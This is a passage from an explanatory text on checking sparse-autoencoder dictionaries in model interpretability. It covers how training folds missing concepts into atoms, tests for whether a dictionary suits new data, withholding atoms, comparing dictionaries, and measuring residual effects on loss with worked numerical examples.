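Training can also keep a missing concept from showing up in the residual. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy under a lasso-type penalty. A missing concept can remain in the residual if its strength varies widely while each atom is inactive. But if "labrador" occurs only when "dog" does, an optimal dictionary with a "dog" atom must mix some of the labrador direction into that atom, even if the two directions were originally perpendicular.

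As a simplified example, suppose the dog concept always has strength one, and half of the dogs are labradors, which add one unit in a perpendicular direction. An atom for dog alone leaves an average of 0.5 units of energy unexplained. If the penalty is negligible, training turns the atom about 32 degrees towards the labrador direction, which reduces the unexplained energy to 0.19. Less than half of the missing energy is then left for the residual test to detect, and the explanation of every dog includes some of the labrador direction.

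Dorrell also uses the conditions to check whether a dictionary still suits new data. For example, two atoms fail the check if one never activates without the other, unless they point in the same direction. An SAE trained on English web pages had no failing pairs among 14 million when Dorrell tested it on the same kind of text, and none on English Wikipedia. Some pairs failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

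A related check tests whether letting an atom respond to a pattern in the residual would improve reconstruction by more than it would increase the penalty. On code, it sometimes did. The clearest cases involved atoms that represented formatting in web pages but responded to blank space in code.

These checks don't need a noise level, because they test whether more training on the new data would change the dictionary. However, they apply to whole datasets, so they can't show that a particular explanation lacks a concept. Passing them is also necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be complete.

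### Other checks on a dictionary

Three other checks can find problems that the size of the residual doesn't reveal.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a known atom and fit again | Which atoms replace it, and how much the residual grows | Concepts that were never in the dictionary and may behave differently |
| Change the dictionary | Whether the explanation depends on one word list or training run | Gaps that all the dictionaries share |
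| Put the residual back | Whether the output depends on what the dictionary left out | The part of a missing concept that other atoms absorbed |

Withholding an atom reproduces Koeppen and Hamilton's mineral experiment. In ordinary least squares, removing atom j while keeping the others increases the squared residual by

x̂ⱼ² ‖P⊥dⱼ‖²

where x̂ⱼ is the atom's weight and P⊥ removes the part of dⱼ that lies in the span of the other atoms. A researcher can calculate this for every atom in a fit. If the increase is usually smaller than the normal variation in the residual, the residual test would probably miss similar concepts that the dictionary lacks.

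After removing an atom from an SAE's dictionary, the researcher has to solve for the remaining weights again. Rerunning the encoder isn't enough, because it scores each atom separately and would give the remaining atoms the same scores as before. Solving again still doesn't fully reproduce a dictionary that never had the atom, since training without it would have changed the other atoms.

Changing the dictionary can show that an explanation depends on a questionable entry, as when clay replaced glass in the fits to Mars. Disagreement between SAEs is harder to interpret because two training runs on the same data can produce different atoms. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) says this inconsistency raises a deeper question about whether SAEs recover the true decomposition at all. *At the Edge of Understanding* cites evidence that the space spanned by the atoms is more consistent than the atoms themselves.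 Two SAEs may therefore leave similar residuals but give different explanations.

To test the residual's effect on the output, a researcher runs the rest of the model on the rebuilt activation, then adds the residual back and runs it again. *VASAE* (2026) uses a standard summary of this comparison:

recovery = 1 − (CE_SAE − CE_original)/(CE_zero − CE_original)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. The subscripts refer to the rebuilt activation, the original one, and a vector of zeros. If the three losses are 3.3, 3.0 and 12, the recovery is 97%, even though the 0.3 rise in loss reduces the typical probability that the model gives to the correct word by about 26%. The recovery is high mostly because replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss so much.

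An average loss can also hide a large effect on a few inputs, so the comparison is worth repeating for the specific answer that needs explaining. Adding a random vector of the same length as the residual to the rebuilt activation would show whether the residual has more effect than an arbitrary change.

Even for one answer, the result can greatly understate how much a missing concept matters. In the "wheel" and "stripes" example, suppose again that the output is the activation's dot product with the missing concept. The original output is 1.10, and the missing concept contributes 0.50 of it. The rebuilt activation gives an output of 0.96, so putting the residual back adds only 0.14. The other 0.36 of the missing concept's contribution is already in the rebuilt activation, attributed to "wheel" and "stripes".
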